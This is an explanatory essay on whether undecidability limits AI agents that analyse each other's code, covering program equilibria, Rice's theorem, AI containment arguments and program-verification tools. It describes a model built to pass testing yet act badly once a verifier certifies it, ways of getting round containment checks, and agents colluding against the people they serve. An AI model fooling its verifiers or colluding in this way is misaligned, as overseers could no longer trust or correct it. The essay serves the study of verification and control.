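# Whether undecidability limits real AI agents that reason about each other

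## Programs that read each other, and what undecidability says about them

In computability theory, a yes-or-no question about programs is *decidable* if some algorithm always halts with the right answer, and *undecidable* if no algorithm does. Whether a program will ever stop running is undecidable, as is nearly every other question about what programs compute. AI agents are programs, and one agent might read another's code to predict its behaviour before trading with it or handing it a task. That agent seems to face a problem that logicians had proved unsolvable by the middle of the last century. How much this matters is disputed. Undecidability may be a barrier to agents that reason about each other, or such agents may run out of computing time, or fail to make sense of a neural network, long before undecidability limits them.

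Open-source game theory, the usual model for this problem, studies games whose players are programs that can read each other's source code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, apply it to software and to companies that read each other's bylaws. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers it a natural model for AI agents that do business with each other, but warns that agents that are transparent to each other could also collude against the people they work for. Below, the *reader* is the agent that analyses another to predict it, and the *opponent* is the agent being analysed, even if its aims are friendly.

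### The program game

The base game is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). The payoffs here are those of Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, with the reader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
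| **Reader defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The player gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. If both players defect for this reason, they get 0 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

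A *program game* puts a stage in front of this. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other player's program as input, and each then outputs C or D. A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by switching to another program alone. The term comes from Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, who had in mind software agents acting for users on the internet. He built on an old observation of John von Neumann's, that a program is a list of instructions and also a file, which other programs can open and compare with something. His example of a program that uses both roles is now generally known as CliqueBot:

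```
CliqueBot(opponent's code):
    if opponent's code = my own code:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

When two CliqueBots play each other, their texts match, so both cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Both payoffs are worse than 2, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by changing from C to D because the other player's choice stays the same. Here the CliqueBot reads the changed code and defects in response.

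Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If both players submit DefectBot, the program that ignores its input and returns D, neither gains by switching. But there are now many other equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that every pair of expected payoffs the players could reach with independent mixed strategies is the payoff of some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what the other could hold them down to, which is 0 in this game.

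A single extra space in one of the two files breaks CliqueBot's equilibrium. The comparison fails, both programs defect, and each player's payoff drops from 2 to 0. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives two similar examples: adding a comment to one program's code, and pairing a copy-checker written in C++ with one written in Python. Programs can fail to cooperate this way even when nobody is hostile. In an example from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), two communities write slightly different versions of CliqueBot, which then defect against each other.

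One could patch the comparison to skip spaces and comments, but it would still fail on renamed variables, reordered lines or a different programming language. CliqueBot's designer presumably wanted it to cooperate with any program that *acts* the right way, however that program is written. Levine likewise concludes that a better cooperator would go by what its opponent does and ignore the syntax. This goal is reasonable, but it changes the kind of question the cooperator has to answer. Comparing two texts is decidable, since a program can go through them character by character and stop, whereas questions about a program's behaviour are undecidable in general.

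### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, on a given input, ever stops. No algorithm solves it for every program and input. Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that Turing did not discuss halting in that paper. He proved that some closely related problems are undecidable, such as whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

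The argument is short. Suppose some procedure H always determined correctly whether a program halts. Then one could write a program q that takes any program p as input, uses H to find out whether p halts when p's own code is the input, and does the reverse: q loops forever if p would halt, and halts if p would loop. Run q on its own code. It halts if and only if it does not halt, which is impossible, so there is no such H. (An opponent in a game can use the same trick and do the opposite of whatever the reader predicts.)

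### Rice's theorem for "this opponent cooperates with me"

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended the result from halting to behaviour in general. In its modern form, *Rice's theorem* is that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. A University of Bristol course page, *Rice's theorem*, gives the example of whether a program returns 0 on input 0. A program that reads another has to decide almost the same thing, namely whether the other program returns C when its input is the first program's source code.

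The proof for that question needs a rule for programs that run forever and never choose an action. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows either admitting only programs that are certain to halt or treating a program that never halts as playing some default action, such as D. We assume a default action for now.

Suppose there were an analyser that accepts any opponent's code, always halts, and is always right about whether that opponent cooperates with the reader. Pick any program M and any input x, and write this opponent:

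```
Opponent(reader's code):
    run M on x
    return C
```

The opponent does not use the reader's code. If M halts on x, the opponent finishes its first line and then cooperates. If M runs forever on x, the opponent never reaches its second line, so it never chooses an action and counts as a defector. The opponent therefore cooperates with the reader exactly when M halts on x. Anyone with the analyser could then solve the halting problem by pasting any M and x into the opponent's template and running the analyser on the result. No algorithm solves the halting problem, so the analyser cannot exist.

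The same argument works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, not just cooperation. If a program that loops forever lacks the property, we can choose a program G that has it and change the template's last line to "act as G would". The new program then has the property exactly when M halts on x, so no algorithm can check the property for every program. If looping programs have the property, the same argument applies to its negation. The result also applies to the obvious repair to CliqueBot, since no algorithm can check whether every possible opponent "behaves exactly as I do".

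The Arbital wiki page *Rice's Theorem* sketches another proof, which uses a fixed-point theorem and doesn't mention halting. By this theorem, for any mechanical rule that rewrites programs, some program computes the same thing before and after the rewriting. If a perfect analyser existed, it could be used to build a rule that replaces every program that cooperates with the reader with DefectBot, and every other program with CooperateBot, which always returns C. This rule would change what every program does to the reader, which contradicts the theorem, so no perfect analyser can exist.

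### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out only a method that accepts every program, always halts and is always right. People can easily read more into it, partly because Rice stated the result strongly, as the absence of any effective general method for getting *any* information of this kind out of a program. But this claim covers only general methods, and his next sentence reads, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

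The theorem has no consequences for any single program. DefectBot is two lines long, and anyone can see what it does. Even for a program that nobody understands, a trivial algorithm gives the right answer, because either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is correct about that program. Finding out which one is correct may be very hard, but that difficulty doesn't come from undecidability, which is a property of questions about infinitely many programs.

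The theorem also permits a perfect analysis of some restricted classes of programs. In Tennenholtz's paper, where program equilibrium began, the programs contain no loops, so they always halt, and running any two against each other shows what they do. Undecidability does not arise in that setting, because the template above needs a language in which M can run forever.

Some questions about programs remain undecidable even when every program is guaranteed to halt. Rice showed that his result still holds when restricted to functions that are defined on every input. For opponents, whether a question is decidable depends on how much behaviour it covers. If all programs halt against each other, as Duclaux and colleagues require, an outside observer can decide whether a particular opponent cooperates with a particular reader by running the two. (A reader that runs its opponent from inside the game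 has further problems if the opponent is also running the reader.) Whether the opponent ever cooperates with anyone remains undecidable. For example, an opponent could measure the length of the code it receives, run a program M on an input x for that many steps, and cooperate only if M has stopped by then. This opponent always halts, but it cooperates with somebody if and only if M halts on x.

A time limit can make a question about programs decidable. Arbital notes that one can determine whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps, and that Rice's theorem does not apply because the question concerns how the program works rather than which function it computes. So if a game's rules count any program that has not answered within a million steps as a defector, "does it cooperate with me?" becomes decidable for all programs, and the only remaining limit is how much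 computing the program reading them can do.

Finally, the theorem applies to methods that must always reach a verdict. A reader without that requirement can run the opponent and wait. If the opponent cooperates, the reader will eventually see it, but if the opponent loops, the reader will wait forever. The reader can also stop at some point and answer "unknown".

### Sound, complete and "unknown"

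An analysis is *sound* for a property if it never certifies a program that lacks the property. It is *complete* if it certifies every program that has the property. Either is easy to achieve alone. An analyser that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, because it certifies nothing, and one that certifies everything is complete. By Rice's theorem, no analysis that takes any program as input and always halts can be both sound and complete for a property like "cooperates with me", because it would certify exactly the programs that cooperate and so decide the property. According to the Bristol course page, the analysers that programmers use to look for errors sometimes miss errors and sometimes report errors that are not there.

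To stay sound, a reader therefore needs three possible answers about how an opponent will act toward it: "cooperates", "defects" and "unknown". It must not treat "unknown" as "defects". Duclaux and colleagues point out that, for readers that search for proofs, failing to prove a statement is different from proving it false.

A program that answers "unknown" about its opponent must still cooperate (C) or defect (D). Critch and colleagues describe two designs that differ mainly in what they do when they find no proof. CUPOD (Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection) searches for a proof that the opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. DUPOC (Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation) searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. Each has a *proof budget* k, the maximum length in characters of the proofs it searches. With a budget of 10, CUPOD cooperates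 with DefectBot, which always defects, because the proof that DefectBot will defect doesn't fit in 10 characters. On the payoffs used here, CUPOD gets −1 and DefectBot gets 3. With a budget of a billion characters, which Critch and colleagues put at around 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and defects. Its analysis is sound at both budgets, but at 10 it is too incomplete to detect even the simplest defector.

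The better default depends on the opponents. Suppose the reader answers "unknown" and every opponent is either a program that always defects or one that does whatever the reader does. If the second kind has probability p, cooperating earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, and defecting earns 0, so cooperation is the better default whenever p is above one third. A reader that often has to answer "unknown" is in effect relying on its guess about the population, and reading the code has helped it little.

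### Which limit comes first

CUPOD failed at a budget of 10 because the proof it needed did not fit within that budget. Rice's theorem played no part, since DefectBot's behaviour is decidable. A reader might also be defeated by *opacity*, a lack of usable information about the opponent, which has little to do with proof length. The opponent's *policy*, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, may be a neural network. The reader may have no access to the network, or may have every number in it and no idea what the numbers do.

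A reader may end with "unknown" for at least three reasons. There may be no algorithm that handles all the opponents it faces, such an algorithm may exist but require too much computation, or the reader may be unable to get or interpret the information the algorithm needs. Each problem has a different remedy, so for agents that exist or could be built, the question is whether computability, computing resources or opacity limits them first.

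## The view that undecidability limits real agents

*Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the simplest version of this view. Thought experiments about AI often assume that an agent with another agent's source code can tell whether the other has some property. By Rice's theorem, no agent can do this reliably for arbitrary code. The post suggests that one AI couldn't blackmail another, because it couldn't determine which decision theory its victim uses. It also suggests that an agent couldn't reliably determine even its own decision theory.

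Commenters correctly answered that the theorem only rules out a method for all programs, whereas a reader has one particular program in front of it. A defender of the view has a good reply, which is that somebody wrote that program, possibly knowing who would read it and wanting the reader to fail. A reader that fails on one program in a billion could ignore the problem if opponents arrived at random, but it may meet that program every time if a competitor can find it and chooses the opponent. The idea of safety in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) accounts for this by requiring worst-case guarantees against an ideal adversary.

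Proponents of this view also argue that the theorems apply to agents with tools, memory and the ability to rewrite themselves, because such agents are general-purpose computers. They add that a guarantee must hold for every program, because an adversary will supply one on which it fails.

### An opponent that does the opposite

Suppose a reader relies on an analyser that takes an opponent's code and answers either "cooperates" or "defects", meaning what that opponent will do against this reader. The analyser always halts and never answers "unknown". In a program game the opponent receives the reader's code, including the analyser, so a player can submit this program:

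```
ContraryBot(reader's code):
    run the reader's analyser on my own code
    if it answers "cooperates":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

The reader runs its analyser on ContraryBot. If the analyser outputs "cooperates", then ContraryBot, which runs the same analyser on the same text, gets the same output and returns D. If the analyser outputs "defects", ContraryBot returns C. The analyser always halts with one of these two outputs, so ContraryBot also halts, and the analyser is wrong in both cases. The argument doesn't depend on how the analyser works, so it applies to proof searches, neural networks and methods that nobody has invented yet.

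ContraryBot refers to its own code, which programs can do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that a running program can copy the part of memory that holds it.

For example, suppose an analyser runs the opponent for up to a million steps and returns "defects" if the opponent hasn't finished. ContraryBot first runs this analyser on itself, which takes more than a million steps. The reader's analyser therefore reaches its limit and wrongly returns "defects", since ContraryBot goes on to return C. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't help, because ContraryBot then takes more than a billion.

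Randomness doesn't help the reader either. Suppose the analyser flips coins that ContraryBot can't see, and answers "cooperates" with probability q. ContraryBot runs the analyser with fresh coins, so it also gets "cooperates", and therefore defects, with probability q. The reader's prediction is right with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half, so the reader does no better than by flipping a fair coin.

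Melo and colleagues apply the same construction to a verifier meant to certify that an AI model gives acceptable outputs on every input. Their contrary model behaves like an ordinary model on most inputs, so it could pass a great deal of testing. On at least one input, it uses the verifier's verdict on its own code and gives an unacceptable output if the verdict is favourable. Brcic and Yampolskiy also list a related result from economics, that no computer can perfectly forecast an economy whose agents know the forecasting program.

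ContraryBot contains the analyser, so, as Melo and colleagues note, it is at least as large as the analyser. It also runs the analyser to the end, so it needs at least as much computation. An opponent can't use this strategy if it lacks the resources to run the analyser or has never seen the analyser's code.

ContraryBot is also a poor competitor. Suppose the reader cooperates when its analyser answers "cooperates" and defects otherwise. If the analyser answers "cooperates", ContraryBot gets 3 and the reader gets −1. But if it answers "defects", as the million-step analyser does, the reader defects and ContraryBot cooperates, so the reader gets 3, the best payoff in the game, even though the prediction was wrong. A player who wanted to win would delete the line that returns C, but the resulting program always defects, and an analyser can predict that correctly. The claim that strategy selects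 the worst case therefore holds only if the least predictable program is also the most profitable, which is not true in this game.

If a reader cooperates when it runs out of time, a selfish opponent can exploit it more simply by idling for a million steps and then defecting. This works because of the reader's time limit and has nothing to do with undecidability.

### Are real agents general-purpose computers?

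The halting problem arises only for programs that can run without a fixed limit. Melo and colleagues explain that most neural networks do have such a limit. A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. If its input is L bits long, one could in principle check all 2^L inputs, so every question about its outputs is decidable, although no computer could finish the check for a realistic L.

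A language model produces text by running its network repeatedly until it produces an end marker. Nothing guarantees that it ever will, so developers cap the number of steps. An agent runs the model inside another loop, in which the model calls tools, receives the results and continues. Without a cap, this outer loop may also never halt. If the agent can also write to a memory that grows as needed, it can in principle carry out any computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports a result by Agarwal (2026) that deciding whether a system satisfies an alignment property on all its inputs is undecidable for architectures that can run any program. For feed-forward networks, which have a fixed number of layers, the same question is decidable because there are only finitely many inputs to check, but it is NP-hard, so no known method answers it quickly in every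 case.

An obvious objection is that no real computer has unlimited memory. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so if it receives no outside input and runs for more than 2^M steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Whether it halts is therefore decidable. Melo and colleagues accept this but answer that checking one computer would take a much bigger one, and checking that one would take a bigger one still. In fact, the checker needs only about twice as much memory, M bits to imitate the machine and M more to count its steps, but it may have to count to 2^M. That running time is a serious obstacle, but it is not undecidability, so a defender who relies on it has given up the claim that undecidability is what limits real agents.

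### From undecidable harm to "cannot be contained"

The best-known paper in this literature, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), applies the argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. In it, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues correctly prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. Their proof uses the template from the proof of Rice's theorem, with harm in place of cooperation. A program called HaltHarm runs a machine T on an input I and then does something harmful, so it causes harm exactly when T halts on I.

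Alfonseca and colleagues add an assumption and a definition to reach the stronger claim in their title. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any other program, because it has to cope with an arbitrarily complex world. They call a machine *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise.

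That definition requires a perfect gate, which closes for every harmful program and opens for every harmless one. The theorem rules out such a gate, but still allows one that opens only for programs with a proof of harmlessness, though this would shut out some harmless programs too. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's co-authors, objects that a containment algorithm might never finish, and that nobody could tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, so it would be unusable. This is a problem only if the AI's operators have to wait for a verdict before they know what to do. If the gate is shut by default, they can stop the analysis at any time and leave it shut.

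In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, disputed the assumption in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. CSER argued that being able to run any program is different from running arbitrary ones, and that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replied that people could work through any program by hand, but that this hardly makes them unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to compute for reasons.

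CSER also objected that the argument proves too much. If the theorem made superintelligence unpredictable, it would also make a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops unpredictable. Engineers routinely predict what their programs will do, and researchers have proved that an operating system was correctly implemented. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The objection clearly applies to *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), which claims that, because of the halting problem, computers can't predict the outcome of their algorithms before executing them, even though they can do so for a program that consists of "return 0".

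This criticism applies less to Alfonseca and colleagues, because they had already moved some way toward their critics' position. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of their paper, called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version limits this claim to "total" containment and states that the halting result doesn't make every program unpredictable. It also allows for approximate methods, which would at best have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. It adds a comment on the busy beaver problem, which is to identify the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts. This problem is undecidable in general, but for any one size some algorithm solves it. The complexity of the algorithm grows without bound as the machines get larger. If the same holds for harm, a correct checker exists for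 every particular system, and the difficulty is in finding and running it.

They still reject formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. They argue that it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, while a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. They may be right, but this is a judgement about existing techniques and doesn't follow from their theorem.

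CSER's reply has a gap because it relies on having one particular program to study. Suppose a single, well-understood agent runs whatever code others send it and then acts on the result. If it accepts HaltHarm together with any T and I, no algorithm can decide for every possible message whether the agent will do harm, even though the agent's own code is known and never changes. An agent with an unrestricted tool for executing code has this problem, which its developers can avoid by limiting what it runs or for how long. CSER also concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and regards this as a great potential source of risk.

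### Agents that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the most ambitious version of the argument. In this paper, an AGI can run any program and modify itself without restriction. Rice's theorem is the obstacle to verifying the alignment of an AGI that stays fixed but faces unlimited inputs. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is a further obstacle, because any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Some safe AGIs may therefore have no proof of safety in the verifier's formal system.

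Gumbau Mezquita answers the objection that hardware is finite by citing Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that exhaustive search can settle whether a single, fixed finite system is safe. The theorem rules out a check that covers all possible finite systems at once, which anyone about to deal with one agent on one machine doesn't need. Gumbau Mezquita wants such a check because a self-modifying agent might turn into any finite system.

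So the argument depends on self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita represents it as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and asks whether the successor is safe if and only if the original was. This question is undecidable for a broad class of rules, by Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same safety status under the rule. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

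That conclusion is too strong. An agent could alternate forever between CooperateBot and a program that recognises DefectBot by comparing texts and cooperates with everyone else. The agent's behaviour would never settle, but it would clearly always cooperate with any reader other than DefectBot.

The paper also needs a result about programs already known to be safe, and the theorem doesn't provide one. Suppose a rule replaces every program with one that never answers, and never answering counts as unsafe. A program then keeps its safety status exactly when it was already unsafe, which is undecidable. But if we know that the program is safe, we also know that its successor won't be. Under some other rules, knowing that the original was safe doesn't settle whether the successor is. This happens if "safe" means answering on input 0 and the successor does on input 0 what the original did on input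 1. Whether self-modification prevents certification therefore depends on the rule, and Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem may not apply if designers permit only a small set of changes.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers a chain of AGIs, each supervising the next, and argues that the top supervisor always lacks a certificate. The argument assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself, which the designer of a checker could forbid. Another theorem shows that if a verifier watches a program on finitely many inputs, some program will behave well on exactly those inputs and badly elsewhere. This is a fair warning about testing, but an agent that can read DefectBot's source code doesn't need to test it. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that whether any deployed system falls into the gaps these theorems describe is an empirical question.

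### What a guarantee can still cover

Brcic and Yampolskiy collect dozens of impossibility results and conclude that the deductive ones, including Rice's theorem, "deny 100%-guarantees for security". In their table, they mark the claim that humans can't control AI as proved only loosely and under degenerate conditions, and they note that the same proof would show that nobody can control a human, or even themselves. They also hold that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable, but leave open how high a probability is enough. Großmann, who argues that alignment is not solvable, also describes the computational results as worst-case results that don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

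Even so, "deny 100%-guarantees" overstates Rice's theorem, because a proof about one program can cover every input that program will receive. Brcic and Yampolskiy also base their conclusion on the fact that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world, so no proof about code fully settles what a machine will do in it. That limitation is real, but it would remain even if every question about programs were decidable.

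A guarantee with exceptions can still be useful, because an incomplete reader is not as bad as an unsound one. A reader that always halts must be unsound or incomplete, but its designer can choose which. A sound reader that returns "unknown" for ContraryBot, and defects whenever it has no certificate of cooperation, gets 2 from every opponent it certifies and at least 0 from all others. It never gets −1, even against an opponent written by an adversary who has read its code.

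Such a reader loses some deals because it defects against opponents that would have cooperated. There are infinitely many such opponents, because if there were only finitely many, the designer could add them to a list and the question would be decidable. But the theorem doesn't determine what share of the reader's actual opponents they make up, and that share could be zero.

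## The view that program analysis works despite Rice's theorem

Companies use tools every day that prove things about programs, such as that a program never divides by zero or that a loop always ends, although such questions are undecidable in general. These tools sometimes have to answer "unknown", and researchers have measured how often this happens with ordinary software. On this view, an agent could analyse its opponents in the same way, getting an answer about many of them and "unknown" about the rest. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2011), who built one of these tools at Microsoft, argue in *Proving Program Termination* that people have read too much into Turing's result, since a tool that can't always give an answer can still be useful.

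Any such tool must give up soundness, completeness or the guarantee that it halts. The main methods differ in which one they give up.

### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. An analyser of this kind runs the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on the values themselves. In interval analysis, the description of a variable is the lowest and highest value it could have. Take this opponent, where x and y are whole numbers of any size:

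```
1  x = 0; y = 0
2  while x < 100:
3      x = x + 1
4      y = y + 1
5  return C if y = 100, else D
```

The program always cooperates, because x and y rise together and both equal 100 when the loop ends. The analyser tries to prove this by working out every value that x and y can have when the program reaches line 2.

On the first arrival x and y are both 0, so both intervals are [0, 0]. One pass through the loop gives 1, and the analyser merges this with the previous interval to get [0, 1]. The next pass gives [0, 2], and so on. After 100 passes the interval for x stops growing, because line 2 only lets values of x below 100 into the loop. The interval for y keeps growing. The analyser stores a separate interval for each variable, so it can't record that x and y are always equal and has to allow for x = 0 together with y = 100. It sends that pair through the loop and gets y = 101, then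 102, and so on, so the analysis never finishes even though the program halts.

*Widening* solves this problem by replacing any bound that has moved since the last pass with infinity. After one pass both intervals become [0, ∞). On the next pass, line 2 cuts x down to [0, 99] and line 3 turns that into [1, 100], while y becomes [1, ∞). Both results fit inside the previous intervals, so further passes would add nothing and the analyser stops. It can then tighten its answer by merging the starting values with the results of the last pass, which gives [0, 100] for x and still [0, ∞) for y.

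The loop ends only when x is at least 100, so x must be exactly 100 at line 5. The analyser proves this in a few passes instead of 100. For y, however, it proves only that the value isn't negative, so it raises a false alarm that the opponent might defect.

The analysis is sound because the intervals contain every value that can occur, and widening guarantees that it halts, but it is not complete. An analyser that also tracked the difference between x and y would avoid the false alarm on this program, since the difference starts at 0 and the loop never changes it. By Rice's theorem, the improved analyser would still raise false alarms on some other programs.

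### Ranking functions

One can prove that a loop ends by finding a whole number that falls on every pass and never drops below zero while the loop runs. A formula for such a number is called a *ranking function*. For the loop above, 100 − x works because it starts at 100 and falls by 1 on each pass, so the loop makes at most 100 passes. Turing described this method in 1949, thirteen years after his paper on undecidability.

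The next loop is harder. Here x and y start as positive whole numbers, and the opponent reads a new message on every pass:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if the next message is "skip n", with n a positive whole number:
        x = x - 1
        y = n
    else:
        y = y - 1
```

Nobody can tell in advance how many passes this loop will make, because the sender can choose n as large as it likes, but the loop always ends. Each pass lowers the pair (x, y) in dictionary order, meaning that it either lowers x or leaves x unchanged and lowers y. Since x can fall only finitely many times, and y can fall only finitely many times between two falls of x, the loop must stop whatever messages arrive. Testing could not show this, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of messages.

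Tools search for ranking functions automatically, usually among simple formulas such as sums of the variables. A tool can try a limited family of formulas and then answer "unknown", which makes it incomplete, or it can keep trying new formulas and risk never halting. For some very short loops, no one knows whether they always end. One such loop halves n if n is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if n is odd, and repeats until n is 1. The Collatz conjecture, open since the 1930s, is that this loop ends for every positive n. The problem set of the main competition for termination tools includes a program that encodes it.

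### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks for bad runs up to a limited length. The tool replaces each loop with k copies of its body. It then writes a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some input leads to a bad outcome within k passes, and gives the formula to a solver.

For the five-line opponent, the bad outcome is D. With k = 10, no run reaches line 5, so the solver finds no bad outcome. With k = 100, the run reaches line 5 with y = 100, and the tool can check that no run needs a 101st pass. This proves that the opponent cooperates, which interval analysis couldn't do. But if line 2 had a billion instead of 100, the tool would need a billion copies of the loop body.

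If the solver finds a bad run, the program can behave that way, provided the formula models it accurately. If the solver finds none but the loop could continue past pass k, the tool loses a different guarantee depending on what its user does next. Treating the program as safe gives up soundness, because an opponent could defect on pass k + 1. Answering "unknown" gives up completeness. Repeatedly raising k gives up guaranteed halting, because the search would never end for a well-behaved program that runs forever.

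### Counterexample-guided refinement

This method starts with a crude model of the program and adds detail only where missing detail causes a false alarm. The model usually tracks a few yes-or-no facts about the variables and ignores everything else.

For the five-line opponent, the tool might start with a model that contains no facts. In that model the loop could make any number of passes and line 5 could return either action, so the tool finds a path that skips the loop and returns D. It then replays this path on the real program. If the replay succeeded, the tool would have found a real way for the opponent to defect. But x starts at 0, so the program has to enter the loop and the path is impossible. The tool then looks for facts that rule the path out, adds them to the model and tries again.

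Two good facts to add are "x = y" and "x ≤ 100". Both hold at the start, and the loop preserves them, because it adds 1 to both variables and only runs while x is below 100. When the loop ends, x is at least 100, so x and y are both 100, which completes the proof that the opponent returns C.

The tool could also choose badly, adding "x = 0" to exclude the path that skips the loop, then "x = 1" to exclude the path with one pass, and so on for about 100 rounds. On a loop with no fixed limit it might never finish, so the method does not guarantee halting. In practice, engineers set a time limit, after which the tool returns "unknown".

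### What the tools have proved about working software

Researchers at the École normale supérieure in Paris built Astrée, an abstract interpreter for the software that controls aircraft. In 2003 they used it to analyse the primary flight-control program of the Airbus A340, which had 132,000 lines of C. The team reported that Astrée raised no false alarms and took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC to prove that the program had no run-time errors, such as divisions by zero or reads beyond the end of an array.

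Reaching zero false alarms took a lot of preparation. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003), by Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, describes reducing about 1,200 false alarms on a program of this family to 11 by studying their causes and adding new kinds of description, including one for the digital filters in flight software. The programs also suited the analysis because they used no recursion and never allocated memory while running. The proof covered only run-time errors, so a program could pass and still steer the aircraft badly.

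Microsoft's SLAM applies counterexample-guided refinement to device drivers, the programs through which Windows operates hardware. It checks that a driver follows rules for using the operating system, such as never trying to take a lock it already holds. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010) report in *SLAM2* that the first released version had a false-alarm rate of 25.7% on drivers written for an older Windows interface. The second version's rate was below 4% on those drivers and below 0.05% on drivers written for a newer interface, which does much of the work that driver authors used to do themselves. Microsoft then required Windows 7 drivers to pass this check. Ball and colleagues name undecidability as one cause of the remaining false alarms, along with shortcuts taken for speed and runs that ran out of time or memory.

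Terminator, a tool built by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, proves that driver code finishes every task it starts, so that the computer doesn't hang. It collects several ranking functions instead of needing one for the whole program, and whenever it finds a path that none of them covers, it looks for another that does. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (2006) reports that the tool could handle more than 20,000 lines of code at a time, including nested loops and pointers.

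These three tools check narrow properties automatically. The seL4 project, which built a small operating-system kernel, was much more ambitious. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that the kernel's C code does only what a formal specification allows, on every input. People wrote the proof, and a computer checked every step. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took around 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code are correct.

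An agent that needs a verdict within minutes can't use the seL4 approach unless somebody has already done the proof. The automatic tools are a better comparison, but the examples given here are their best-known successes, so they don't show how often such tools fail.

### How often the answer is "unknown"

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) gives the best public figures on this. Each tool receives a program and a property, for instance that the program never reaches a certain error or that its arithmetic never overflows, and has 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory to decide whether the property holds. For many answers it must also supply evidence that a separate program can confirm. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, give results on 36,402 tasks for programs written in C. These are the three best tools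 overall:

| Tool | Solved | Right but unconfirmed | Wrong | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 (45.5%) | 736 (2.0%) | 10 | 19,106 (52.5%) |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 (59.4%) | 930 (2.6%) | 4 | 13,836 (38.0%) |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 (44.4%) | 347 (1.0%) | 5 | 19,892 (54.6%) |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the others, so it includes time-outs and crashes as well as explicit answers of "unknown". CPAchecker solved more tasks, but UAutomizer won because the scoring stops the largest categories from dominating.

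The leading tools fail to reach a verdict on between a third and just over half of the programs, but the verdicts they do reach are almost never wrong. UAutomizer gave 10 wrong answers out of more than 17,000. Beyer and Strejček explain that teams can run their tools on the competition's tasks beforehand and fix mistakes, so the error rate on new programs is probably a little higher.

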